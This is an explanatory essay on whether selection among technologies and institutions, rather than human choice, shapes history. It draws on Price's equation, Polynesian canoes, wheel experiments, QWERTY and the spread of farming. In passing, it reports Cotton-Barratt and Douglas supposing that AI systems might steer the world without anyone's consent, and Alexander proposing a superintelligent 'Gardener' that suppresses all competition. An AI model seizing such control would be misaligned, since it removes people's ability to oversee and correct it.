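# Whether competition between institutions and technologies decides the future regardless of what people want

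## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Many writers on history and the long-term future hold that technologies, firms, states and cultures evolve much as living species do. Variants compete, the ones that grow and win leave more copies behind, and over centuries this competition shapes the world more than anyone's plans do. On this view, people invent ploughs, factories and standing armies, but these spread because groups that adopt them push out or absorb groups that do not, rather than because anyone decides that humanity should live with them. Most of these writers are pessimistic, since a process that favours whatever spreads will not necessarily favour what is good for people.

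The key term is selection, which means change in a population that occurs because some variants have traits that lead them to survive, spread or be copied more than others. A variant's fitness is the number of successors or copies it leaves, relative to its rivals. Human interests cover both people's welfare and what they would choose for themselves. These can conflict, since people sometimes choose things that make them ill.

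The argument bundles three claims:

1. Technologies and institutions evolve by selection.
2. Selection outweighs deliberate choice in settling which of them prevail.
3. What selection favours departs from human interests.

These claims can be true or false separately. Restaurants in a city may evolve by selection, as good ones open branches and bad ones close, and still give diners roughly what they want. In that case the first claim is true and the third is false. A technology may spread by selection for decades and then be banned, which counts against only the second claim. A ruler may also impose a policy that everyone else hates, causing harm without any selection, so the fact that everyone dislikes an outcome is not enough to show that selection produced it.

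### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

The novelist Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, included in *Canterbury Pieces*. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that would one day hold supremacy over people.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) developed the idea at length in *Meditations on Moloch*, which centers on the multipolar trap. In such a trap, several parties compete for one thing and can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who make the trade prosper, and those who refuse drop out. Once everyone left has made it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up. In one of his examples, rats on an island have plenty to eat and spend their spare time on art. Their numbers rise until food runs short. A sect that abandons art to forage full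 time loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art, though none ever decided that art should end. In another, a garment maker would like to pay his workers more but cannot, because cheaper rivals, who may be just as kind as he is, would take his customers.

Alexander gives four reasons why the world is not already as bad as this reasoning implies. Resources are sometimes so plentiful that wasteful habits survive. Workers' bodies have limits, so driving them harder eventually yields less. Markets and elections reward firms and politicians partly for giving customers and voters what they want. People also coordinate through law, custom and government. He expects technology to erode the first three. For example, a coffee plantation has to keep its pickers content only until robots can pick coffee more cheaply. He thinks coordination is too weak to restrain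 competition alone, because any society that isolates itself still faces competitors outside. His solution is a superintelligent "Gardener" that shares human values and can suppress all competition.

Alexander's examples do not all support the same claim. The rat story involves selection, because sects with different habits leave different numbers of successors. But the essay also describes an imaginary country, with no selection at work, where every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who stops. Everyone hates the rule, but it lasts because nobody can safely be the first to break it. Alexander himself sets apart several real cases in which competition is too weak to force a race to the bottom but a bad arrangement persists anyway. In one, scientists would all prefer stricter statistical methods, but any who switched alone would lose out. Such cases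 show that shared wishes do not always decide outcomes, but they do not show that selection decides them.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, attributes the pessimism to an apparent assumption that people are 100% selfish, and proposes that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. This answer helps where a small sacrifice by each person would solve the problem. It helps less with the rats, because a sect that forages more grows faster whether it does so from greed or from love of its young.

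In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, the economist Robin Hanson makes the broadest historical claim, that competition among species, cultures, nations, empires, towns, firms and political factions explains most of history's overall trends. He grants that plans have often made a noticeable difference to the details. He says people accept this about the past but think in terms of design when they imagine a hopeful future. His example is H. G. Wells, who derived a dystopia from selection in *The Time Machine* and a utopia from conscious planning in *Things to Come*. Hanson doubts that planning can take over, because the complex structures people build to overrule competition decay over time. He argues that a world government strong enough to manage competition would probably also forbid settlement of other stars, because this would threaten its control, and that as the government slowly decayed,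 civilisation would decline with it.

In this short post, Hanson asserts the historical claim more than he defends it, and he refers readers elsewhere for the evidence on rot. He also explains the taste for design as a return, in rich societies, to the attitudes of foragers, who he says decided things by consensus. The belief could be correct even if that is where it comes from. He does not share Alexander's horror. Others often call his competitive forecasts dystopian, but he ends by asking how to promote the best kinds of competing units. So he holds the first two claims firmly and the third loosely at most.

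In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas argue the opposing view, though they concede that forces nobody deliberately chose still do most to shape the world today. They describe physics, biological evolution and early cultural change as blind, because none of them produced its successor with any foresight. Humans can look ahead, and already steer competently at small and medium scales, as when they plan a building or run a mass vaccination campaign. They do worse at larger scales because they understand long-run effects poorly, care mostly about the near future, and coordinate badly. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas treat these barriers as matters of degree. Their best guess is that some agent or coalition will very probably, at some point, understand enough, care enough and coordinate well enough to decide which new forces arise at all. They call this shift the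 choice transition, and think that AI may bring it about and that the world would be unlikely ever to reverse it. They do not promise that it would go well, since the choosers could be the citizens of a well-informed democracy, a small group, or AI systems that steer without anyone's consent.

Hanson barely disagrees with Cotton-Barratt and Douglas about the past. Their main disagreement is over whether a structure that suppresses competition can last. Hanson expects it to decay, while Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that a force able to see new rivals coming and understand changes inside itself could keep its position indefinitely. No such structure has ever existed, so the evidence must come from smaller attempts. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list several, including the framing of the US constitution, the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations. They acknowledge that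 the number and skill of the supporters explain only part of how such projects fared, and that every project had important consequences its founders did not foresee.

### What counts as selection

The first claim needs a test, because resemblance between a factory and an organism proves little. The usual test comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, a paper on human cooperation, applies it to culture. Lewontin's three conditions are variation (members of a population have different traits), heredity (offspring resemble their parents in the relevant respects) and differences in fitness (members with different traits leave different numbers of offspring). None of these conditions requires genes. If someone learns a social norm from several older people, those people are the learner's "cultural parents", and heredity holds if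 learners tend to end up with their cultural parents' norms.

All three conditions must hold at once. If every workshop in a trade uses the same method, there are no differences to select among. If new workshops pick their methods at random, regardless of who trained them, one method's success has no effect on which methods the next generation uses. And if users and non-users do equally well, any change in the method's share must have a cause other than selection.

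An equation by George Price, who worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he turned to evolutionary theory, makes the idea exact. It compares an old population with the one that succeeds it:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

The letter i labels one member of the old population, such as a workshop, and zᵢ is the value of its trait. For a trait that a workshop either has or lacks, zᵢ is 1 or 0, and the average z̄ is the share of workshops that have it. Δz̄ is the change in that average from the old population to the new. The workshop's fitness, wᵢ, is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δzᵢ is the average trait value of the workshop's successors minus its own. E is the average over the old population. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their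 averages.

Each old workshop counts in the new population in proportion to its fitness, so the new average trait is E(wᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)) divided by w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives E(wᵢzᵢ) − w̄z̄ + E(wᵢΔzᵢ). The first two terms are, by definition, the covariance of fitness and trait. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, scales fitness to average one, so w̄ drops out. He calls the covariance selection and the remaining term transmission, meaning every systematic difference between parents and their offspring.

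Suppose half of all workshops in a trade use a certain method. Workshops that use it leave an average of 1.2 successors each, counting new workshops that learn the trade from them, and the others leave 1.0. Out of every 100 workshops, the 50 users leave 60 successors and the 50 non-users leave 50, so the method's share rises from 50% to 60 in 110, or 54.5%. In the equation, average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.6 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives the rise of about 4.5 percentage points.

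Then suppose that a tenth of those who inherit the method drop it, perhaps because it makes the work miserable. Six of the 60 give it up, leaving 54 out of 110, so the method's share ends at 49.1%, below where it started. The transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, which slightly outweighs the selection term of 0.05. The method still has the higher fitness, but a fairly modest amount of choice has cancelled its advantage.

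By the same arithmetic, people can readily resist a method with a 20% advantage, but only if they keep doing so in every generation. If they drop it in one generation only, the next round of selection lifts its share from 49.1% to 53.6%, so the refusal achieves almost nothing. If a tenth of its users drop it in every generation, and nobody takes it up afresh, the share drifts down and settles at 40%. If one in six or more drop it every time, the method eventually disappears.

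Price's equation does not predict any of this. The fitnesses and the rate of dropping out were assumed, and the equation only separated their effects. Some critics have compared it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it makes no forecast and values it as a definition general enough to cover things that are not alive. He adds a refinement that matters for small populations such as the world's states. A covariance can arise by luck, as when the three countries that share some custom all happen to strike oil. To exclude luck, fitness has to mean the average number of successors a variant would leave across the different ways events might have gone.

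### Where choice enters

It is tempting to read the first term as blind competition and the second as human choice. Neither half of that is right.

The transmission term covers all change not caused by selection. A paper on the rules of online communities, *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, groups all of it under "stochastic forces", which shows how loose the category is. The category includes deliberate rejection of a method as well as forgetting, misunderstanding and drift, which is cultural change that does not come from differences in success.

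The selection term can also include people's choices. Selection is blind when no one directs it and the only test is what survives and gets copied. In artificial selection, people decide what gets copied, as dog breeders do. If customers choose the workshops that use the new method because they like its products, the figure of 1.2 reflects their choices. Butler recognized this in 1863, when he wrote that usefulness to man plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He still concluded that machines would prevail, reasoning that people would keep making them more capable because they benefited from doing so.

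His reasoning is more careful than it looks, because choosing between items differs from choosing between outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the example of meat. Many people prefer to eat it, and markets combine their individual preferences into a system of factory farms that many find repugnant. People chose what to buy, but nobody chose the system. The level at which people choose therefore matters to the second claim. A breeder who can see the whole herd and decides which animals mate is directing the outcome. A million buyers who each pick the cheaper egg are also doing artificial selection, but one egg at a time, and the overall result may be as unplanned as that of natural selection.

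### Objections to the analogy

The most common objection is that human invention has a direction, whereas genetic mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a fisherman who wants to catch a certain fish, pictures different hooks, imagines how each would work and makes the most promising one. Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be random, so directed invention doesn't rule out selection. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built many of the standard mathematical models of cultural change, include it in those models under the name "guided variation". But the more people improve their designs by thinking ahead, the less remains for selection to explain, and the appearance of good design stops being evidence for selection.

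In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers of the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In one run, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In another, learners picked their teachers at random but tended to forget the surprising parts of songs. In a third, singers with complicated songs had prestige and attracted more learners, but forgetting had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. The songs grew simpler in all three runs, along almost identical curves. Selection caused the change in the first run, was absent from the second and favoured complicated songs in the third. The simulation doesn't show how often real cultures resemble the third run, but it shows that a practice's steady spread is not enough to conclude,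 as people often do, that selection spread it.

In a related objection, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that people mostly reconstruct what they learn instead of copying it. For example, a student taking notes in a lecture silently corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake, and a child learning the word "dog" can imitate the sound but has to work out the meaning from clues. When many people reconstruct something in the same way, their versions converge on certain forms, which Claidière and colleagues call attractors. This happens with basic colour words. Human eyes respond to colour alike, so each learner's idea of a typical red moves towards the same shade, whatever samples the learner saw. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that much culture passes through argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, whose usual function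 may not be faithful reproduction.

Boyd and Richerson reply to this, as Claidière and colleagues report, that copying can be sloppy in each person and still accurate across the population. Learners can average what they copy from several people, or can all copy the same few, and either way individual errors tend to cancel out. This seems right for random errors, but it does not deal with errors that all lean the same way. If five versions have each drifted towards the same simple form, their average has too. Laboratory evidence suggests that this shared bias is strong. Nettle describes experiments in which one person hears a story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third. Each teller has exactly one successor, so selection cannot operate, yet within a few steps the material changes greatly and in consistent directions. Similar chains have produced grammatical regularity and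 the rhythmic patterns common in the world's music.

This quarrel is partly about words. Claidière and colleagues define attraction so widely that selection becomes a special form of it, and *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* stresses that the factors behind attraction include features of the environment as well as of the mind. But the idea of attraction matters, because it shows that selection and deliberate choice are not the only ways a practice can change. A practice may change in a steady direction because people's minds alter it that way, even if no rival practice loses and no one intends the result. The outcome will suit human memory and taste, but it won't necessarily benefit people. In one experiment that Nettle cites, people both preferred disgusting stories and made stories more disgusting as they passed them on.

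Borrowing across lineages raises another difficulty. A boatbuilder can copy a sail from one neighbour and a hull from another, whereas a cat cannot take up a useful trait from a dog. Price's equation allows a descendant to have several ancestors with different degrees of influence, but only if someone can trace the links. Sometimes the influences are too many or too faint to trace. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as saying that "if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all." Influence can also run both ways. If two researchers revise a theory by sending drafts back and forth, each is both ancestor and descendant, and the number of "copies" either one left has no clear meaning. Boyd and Richerson's classic models avoid the problem by assuming that a person acquires a trait once in a lifetime. This assumption fits the sounds of a first language fairly well but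 fits political opinions poorly.

Several of these objections raise the question of which units to count. In biology the obvious unit is the organism, but in culture it might be the person, the song, a single performance of the song, the firm, or the rule the firm follows. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen, who work on the theory of economic institutions, answer with what they call generalised Darwinism. They treat variation, inheritance and selection as abstract principles whose mechanisms may differ to any degree between domains, and intention as one of the things to be explained within the scheme. For organisations, they point to routines, a firm's settled ways of working, as something that successors can inherit.

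This defends the possibility of cultural selection very well, but it does not establish any instance of it. Nor does it answer Nettle's complaint that one can always stretch the word "Darwinian" until it fits, so the useful question is whether the label helps. Gardner's analysis suggests that anyone who claims selection is at work should be able to name the unit that leaves successors, the population it belongs to, the trait in question and the measure of success. That looks feasible for a canoe design or a chain of shops, but close to hopeless for "capitalism" or "modernity", because there may be only one of each.

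### Two kinds of harm, and the evolutionary future

Competition can go against people's interests in two quite different ways, and writers on the subject often run them together.

The argument rests partly on the idea of negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off, by its own standards, than an available agreement would. If two states each double their armies to match the other, they end up no safer and much poorer. Both would gain from a treaty if each could trust the other to keep it.

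In the other kind of harm, some values lose to others. A town whose shops close one day a week loses trade to a town whose shops never close, and after two generations the whole region works seven days. The people of the second town may feel that nothing has gone wrong, in which case they have no reason to sign an agreement that would undo their success. Better coordination can in principle cure the first kind of harm, but it can do little about the second, because the parties want different things. The second kind matters most to the question, raised by Joe Carlsmith and others, of whether good values could compete successfully in the settlement of space. The rats in Alexander's essay are an example of both kinds. Those who gave up art to survive lost by their own standards, but their great-grandchildren, who never knew art, may not miss it.

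Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is about evolutionary futures, in which competition between actors makes the world develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. To qualify, the world must differ significantly and persistently from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, had they been able to steer. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody is still a chosen future if the dominant actors might have bargained their way to it. Markets and elections do not count if someone set them up to serve an end. Assadi treats human extinction as a separate topic, even when a failure to cooperate causes it.

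Assadi sees two routes to such a future. Competition might settle into a pattern that lasts indefinitely, which becomes more likely if technology stops advancing and nothing new upsets the winners. Or competition might change what the actors value. A later generation could then gain full control of its destiny and use it to pursue aims that competition had instilled in it.

Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future doesn't depend on whether that future is good or bad. A future nobody would have chosen might turn out well, and one chosen by a few dominant actors would not count as evolutionary even if it were dreadful for everyone else. So evidence that the world is drifting in an unchosen direction supports the argument's second claim but doesn't settle the third.

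Assadi also considers the most natural objection to the second claim, that many practices in the modern world persist even though they seem to be competitive handicaps. For example, some countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer. He accepts that such practices persist now but gives two reasons this may not last. First, wealth per person is far above subsistence and growing, which leaves room for uncompetitive choices, but that room will shrink if output stops growing and population catches up. Second, technology now changes too fast for any set of institutions to keep its advantage long enough to displace the others. Both reasons depend on assumptions about the distant future, and the first assumes that population will grow again when it can. They therefore show only that the present freedom to make uncompetitive choices might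 be temporary. Assadi thinks the question is open, and names a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders as the conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future.

### Three questions for each case

The three claims turn into three questions, which apply equally to a Polynesian canoe, an early farming village and an AI developer.

1. Is there heritable variation in success? Something has to differ between rivals, pass to successors, and do better or worse because of the difference. If a practice spread because everyone independently saw its merits, or because minds bend it that way, the answer is no, however steady the spread.
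2. Is selection stronger than deliberate choice? The most telling evidence comes from people who tried to refuse a winning practice: how many they were, how long they kept it up, and whether they or the practice gave way.
3. Does what wins differ from what people want? The answer may depend on whether the measure is welfare or choice, on whose interests count, and on whether everyone lost or only those who held the losing values.

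## Canoes, wheels and keyboards: whether technologies evolve

In 1908 the French philosopher Émile Chartier, who wrote under the name Alain, applied Darwin's reasoning to boats. Every boat is a copy of another boat, he argued, and a badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. He concluded that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats." If he was right, boats meet Lewontin's conditions for selection without anyone planning their improvement. A century later, biologists looked for signs of this selection in Polynesian canoes.

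### Polynesian canoes

Polynesia suits the purpose because its canoes had a common origin and a long time to diverge. A single cultural group began to settle the region about 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, then spread out into related societies that lived in relative isolation. Rogers and Ehrlich, in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008), took their data from *Canoes of Oceania*, a three-volume survey from the 1930s that drew on explorers' accounts and museum pieces. They recorded whether each of 134 design traits was present or absent in ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. They classed 96 traits, such as how an outrigger (the float fixed alongside a hull to steady it) was lashed, as functional because they might affect whether a crew came home. The other 38 were symbolic, such as carved figureheads and inlaid shell.

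Rogers and Ehrlich then calculated a Jaccard distance for each pair of island groups, which is the number of traits found in only one group divided by the number found in at least one. If two groups have 20 functional traits between them and 8 occur in only one group, the distance is 0.4. Traits that both groups lack are not counted, since a shared absence often means only that a change never happened. They assumed that faster change would leave larger distances.

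The functional distances were smaller than the symbolic ones. By a standard test, the odds of this arising by chance were about one in 80 million, but such tests may not be valid here because the distances are not independent, since each island group appears in ten of the 55 pairs. Rogers and Ehrlich therefore shuffled the labels, assigning traits at random to a "functional" set of 96 and a "symbolic" set of 38. Only 56 of 10,000 shuffles produced a difference as extreme as the real one.

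Rogers and Ehrlich attribute the slower change in functional features to negative selection, which removes new variants that work less well than existing ones. Simulations of long voyages suggest that deaths could have approached 50%, so selection may have been strong. But the test was easy to pass because they predicted only that functional and decorative features would change at different rates. They would have interpreted faster functional change as a sign of positive selection, in which improvements spread. They also suggest that islanders may have changed their decorations quickly on purpose, to distinguish themselves from their neighbours. The gap could therefore come from fast decorative change as much as from slow functional change, and the data contain no neutral rate that would separate the two.

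Even if selection did keep hull designs stable, it may have come from the builders rather than the sea. Rogers and Ehrlich accept that builders would have taken care to keep designs that worked. A table of traits would show the same pattern whether builders rejected bad hulls on the beach or storms sank them. Nobody recorded how many canoes of each design sank or how often each design was copied, so Rogers and Ehrlich inferred differences in fitness without measuring them. *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, a follow-up by Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009), also found signs of exchange between islands and of a serial founder effect, in which each party of settlers carries only part of its homeland's repertoire and the other designs are lost by accident.

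Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, addressed the complaint that the 2008 result was ambiguous. They merged or dropped traits after considering how canoes work, which left 65. They then compared 27 statistical models to find what best predicts where each trait occurs. Some models used cultural inheritance, meaning the order in which people settled the islands and the zones within which they later traded. Others used ecology, such as whether an island was a low atoll or a high volcanic one. A third group used both, and two simple baseline models used neither.

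Across all 65 traits, the four best models combined inheritance with ecology. Together they received 99% of the statistical weight, a measure of how well each model performs relative to the others. The leading model, with 67%, included only settlement order and island type. None of the models explained decoration well, but the revised list contained only four decorative traits, too few to support much of a conclusion.

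Both history and environment seem to have shaped canoes, but some details do not fit a simple pattern of descent. In several models, a trait was less likely to appear on an island group if it was common in the region the settlers had come from. Hawaii and New Zealand, which people reached late, had only 24 and 23 of the 65 traits. Beheim and Bell suggest that abundant resources freed builders from old constraints. New Zealand's trees were so large that a single trunk made a stable hull, and outriggers and double hulls eventually disappeared there. Maori speakers dropped some of the words for outrigger parts and applied others to single-hulled canoes. The low counts may also partly reflect gaps in the records, since scholars interested in how designs spread across Polynesia may have paid less attention to designs found only at the end of the route.

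### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Maxime Derex and three colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in Lille, published in 2019, to test whether people could improve a device over several generations without understanding it. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each of its four spokes carried a weight with 12 possible positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while a centre of mass above the axle and towards the downhill side gives it a better start. The fastest wheels compromise between the two.

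Students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour among the first students to 145.7 among the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. To measure understanding, the researchers also showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. Average scores did not improve, at 4.60 among the first students and 4.47 among the last.

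In 14 further chains, students also wrote a theory for their successor, but this made no clear difference to the wheels' speeds. Most of the inherited theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and students who received one about a single factor ended up understanding that factor better and the other one worse. For example, a student told to keep the weights balanced near the axle mostly built balanced wheels, and so didn't learn how unbalanced ones performed.

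The experiment is weaker evidence for blind selection than it first appears. The students wanted speed, saw how fast each wheel went and chose what to try next. Their choices were far from random, since from the start they favoured arrangements that helped the wheel to accelerate. Each student also had exactly one successor, as in the storytelling chains that Nettle describes, so any selection took place among wheels, as students picked the faster ones. The experiment therefore shows artificial selection by people who knew what they wanted but had a poor understanding of how the wheel worked.

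Other researchers doubt that the students understood the wheel so poorly. François Osiurak's team in Lyon noticed that the questions in the Lille test offered a third answer, "no difference", which was never correct. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time and lost marks for reasons unrelated to what they knew. A member of the team recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that they rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that answer, and added a control group who never used the wheel. In the new experiment, participants' understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

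For *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. Like the Lyon team, they removed the "no difference" answer, but scores on the ten questions were still unrelated to wheel speed. The quality of the written theories, however, rose over the first four generations, and people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

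This criticism of the test seems right, but it doesn't show that understanding caused the improvement. A person who inherits a fast wheel has better evidence for writing a good theory, so better wheels could have led to better theories. Defenders of the Lille result also point out that it was meant to show only that a technology's improvement need not depend on how well individuals understand it, not that reasoning plays no part. The later experiments are compatible with that narrower claim.

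None of the three versions closely resembles making a real tool. Participants adjusted four weights by moving sliders on a computer screen, and saw an exact speed after every attempt. Many of those in Gothenburg were surprised to discover that there was a physical wheel in the room. A canoe builder had far more to vary, and learned how good a hull was from occasional voyages in changing weather. That could make reasoning more valuable than it was in Lille, because trial and error would be slow and deadly. It could also make correct reasoning harder, so that builders relied more on copying canoes that had come back safely.

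### Invention by combination

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that new technologies arise mainly as combinations of existing ones. He starts from the problem that small changes to a piston engine cannot turn it into a jet, just as moving weights along a spoke cannot turn a wheel into something else. Each technology is made of parts that are themselves technologies, and once it works it can become a part of others. The inventors of the jet engine wanted to fly faster and higher than propellers allowed, and they combined compressors, combustion chambers and turbines, all of which had earlier forms in other machines. Arthur accepts that variation and selection refine a technology once it exists, but he argues that they do not explain how radically new ones begin.

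Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea in a 2006 computer model. Their program began with a simple logic circuit and wired copies together at random. When a combination met a need on a list, the program kept it as a component for later combinations. It eventually built a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are more than 10 to the power 177,554 possible functions of that size, so a blind search would have practically no chance of finding the right one. The program succeeded because it could build on simpler circuits that had already proved useful for something else. When those intermediate steps were missing, complicated circuits failed to appear.

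The model complicates Arthur's contrast with Darwin, since it generates combinations at random and selects among them using a list of needs. Combination changes the size of the jumps that variation can make, but there must still be a test of which jumps are worth keeping. Combination also occurs in biology, where the structures that power animal cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but it is rare among animals and routine in technology.

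In *Phylogenetics and Material Cultural Evolution* (2007), Ilya Tëmkin and Niles Eldredge examined how copying between makers affects family trees of technologies. Eldredge is a palaeontologist who also collects cornets, the brass instruments that makers developed in the 1820s by adding valves to a coiled horn. Biologists reconstruct ancestry by coding the features of each species and searching for the branching tree that requires the fewest changes. Fossils rarely allow such a tree to be checked, but patents, catalogues and dated instruments document much of the cornets' history. The computed trees matched that history poorly. Makers had copied valves and tubing layouts from rivals, so features crossed from one line of instruments to another, and a maker could also return to a feature that others had abandoned.

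Polynesian builders did the same. Beheim and Bell describe a large Fijian double canoe whose builders took its sailing rig from Micronesia. Builders in Tonga and Samoa then used the Fijian design as a model. Yet Beheim and Bell found little sign in their statistical models that trade between islands mattered. They suspect this reflects their sample and coding more than the real history. If so, even careful methods can miss borrowing that is clear from the historical record.

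Selection still happens when technologies borrow parts from one another, but it then makes more sense to follow the parts than the whole technologies. The cornet lost most of its popularity to the trumpet in the twentieth century, but the type of piston valve that had become standard on cornets kept spreading because trumpets use it too. A technology can also return after it dies out, as when modern crews sailed replicas of the old voyaging canoes, whereas an extinct species leaves nothing that can breed.

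The first claim therefore holds for technology in a limited form. Designs inherit from earlier designs, and those that work better tend to last. But the comparison with biological evolution fails where it requires blind variation or separate lineages, and there people's foresight can have more influence.

### The keyboard dispute

Even if people do much of the selecting, the technologies that survive may not serve them well. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout won through early accidents. It emerged from efforts in the 1870s to stop the metal arms of a typewriter from jamming. Typists then learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. The more people used it, the more reason the next person had to choose it, however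 good or bad the layout itself was. David cited US Navy experiments which suggested that retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1936, would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputed the evidence for Dvorak's layout. It found that the Navy study had treated the scores of its two groups of typists differently, in ways that favoured Dvorak, and that Dvorak himself was serving as the Navy's expert on such studies. A 1956 trial by Earle Strong for the US government favoured QWERTY. His typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to recover their old speed on the new layout. They then improved less than QWERTY typists who received extra training. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias in turn. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that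 QWERTY had faced real competition from other keyboards in its early decades, including in public typing contests.

They argue more broadly that if a rival layout were much better, an employer or manufacturer could profit by paying for the retraining. If a layout makes a typist 5% faster but takes 100 hours to learn, the typist must use it for 2,000 hours to recover the time, which isn't worthwhile for many people who already know QWERTY. Once everyone has learned an inferior layout, keeping it can be sensible rather than a failure, even if it would have been better to start with a different one.

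That reply works less well for beginners, who have no old skill to lose. They still learn QWERTY because it is on nearly every machine they will use. But most computers now let users switch to Dvorak's layout for free, and very few people do. This suggests that any advantage is small, though there could still be a modest one that never seems worth the trouble of switching. QWERTY shows that an early lead can protect a technology from its rivals, but it is poor evidence that the winner seriously harms its users.

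But technologies also affect people who don't use them. Rogers and Ehrlich list warfare, fishing and migration among the activities in which a better canoe could bring success. A hull that carried raiders safely to another island served its crew, so builders would have had good reason to copy it, even though the people being raided had no say.

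## The spread of farming: a way of life that won while health declined

Farming affected even people who never took it up. Until about 11,500 years ago, people lived by hunting animals and gathering wild plants. Then some groups in southwest Asia began growing crops, and others did so independently in China, Mexico, New Guinea and a few more places. Over thousands of years, farmers took over most of the land they could use, although many early farmers seem to have been smaller and sicker than the hunter-gatherers they replaced. This makes farming the standard example of an outcome that nobody chose, and Assadi uses it as his main historical case.

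### How farmers could outnumber foragers

The mechanism starts with how much food a piece of land provides. Bowles and Choi (2016), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution*, cite an estimate that one hectare of wheat, grown with the methods of Europe's early farmers, could supply more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed in a year. Foragers who probably lived much as people did before farming used about 6,000 hectares per family of five. Farming villages also needed woodland and pasture, so the difference in population density was smaller than these figures imply, but still very large.

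The extra food supports more people. Foragers move often, which makes small children hard to raise, while settled parents can have children closer together. As farming populations grow, they come into conflict with foragers over land and tend to win because they outnumber them. In Assadi's account, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Farmers may also have been better armed, because they had stores and livestock to protect from looters.

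Even a tiny difference in growth can eventually make farmers the majority. Suppose the number of foragers stays constant while the number of farmers grows by 0.1% a year, so that a village of 1,000 gains one person annually. Over 3,000 years, the number of farmers grows about 20-fold (1.001^3,000). If they began as 1% of the population, they would make up about 17% after 3,000 years and about 80% after 6,000.

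As with the workshops' method, a small but steady refusal would have stopped farming from spreading. The farmers' advantage is only about 2.5% per 25-year generation. If one in 40 of their children had gone back to foraging in each generation, and nobody had moved the other way, farming would not have gained any ground. But people would have had to keep this up for 120 generations to hold farming back for 3,000 years.

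### Food for an hour's work

None of these steps requires farmers to live better than foragers. The usual explanation was that people took up farming because it gave them more food for their work. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested this by comparing calories per hour of work. He collected 15 estimates for cereals grown with hand tools, nearly all from the twentieth century, and five for foraging, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay. He counted all the hours of work, including those spent growing grain that would rot in storage or serve as seed.

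He also counted the time spent preparing the grain, which was often longer than the time in the fields. In one Mexican village in 1944, an hour of growing maize yielded 1.58 kilograms. Grinding the edible share of that with stone tools would have taken more than two hours. On average, farming produced 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and foraging produced 1,662, so farmers got 63% as much.

There are only five foraging estimates, and one, a reconstruction for the Great Basin in the western United States, is much higher than the rest. Without it, the foraging average is still about 1,420, higher than any of the 15 farming estimates. Most of the likely errors also favour farming. Recent farmers had metal tools and improved crops, while recent foragers have often lived on poor land because farmers had taken the best. But land shortage could have lowered recent farmers' yields, so Bowles raised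 the farming figures by about 8%. When he also allowed for the risk of relying on a few crops and the wait between planting and eating, the ratio fell slightly further, to 58% or 59%.

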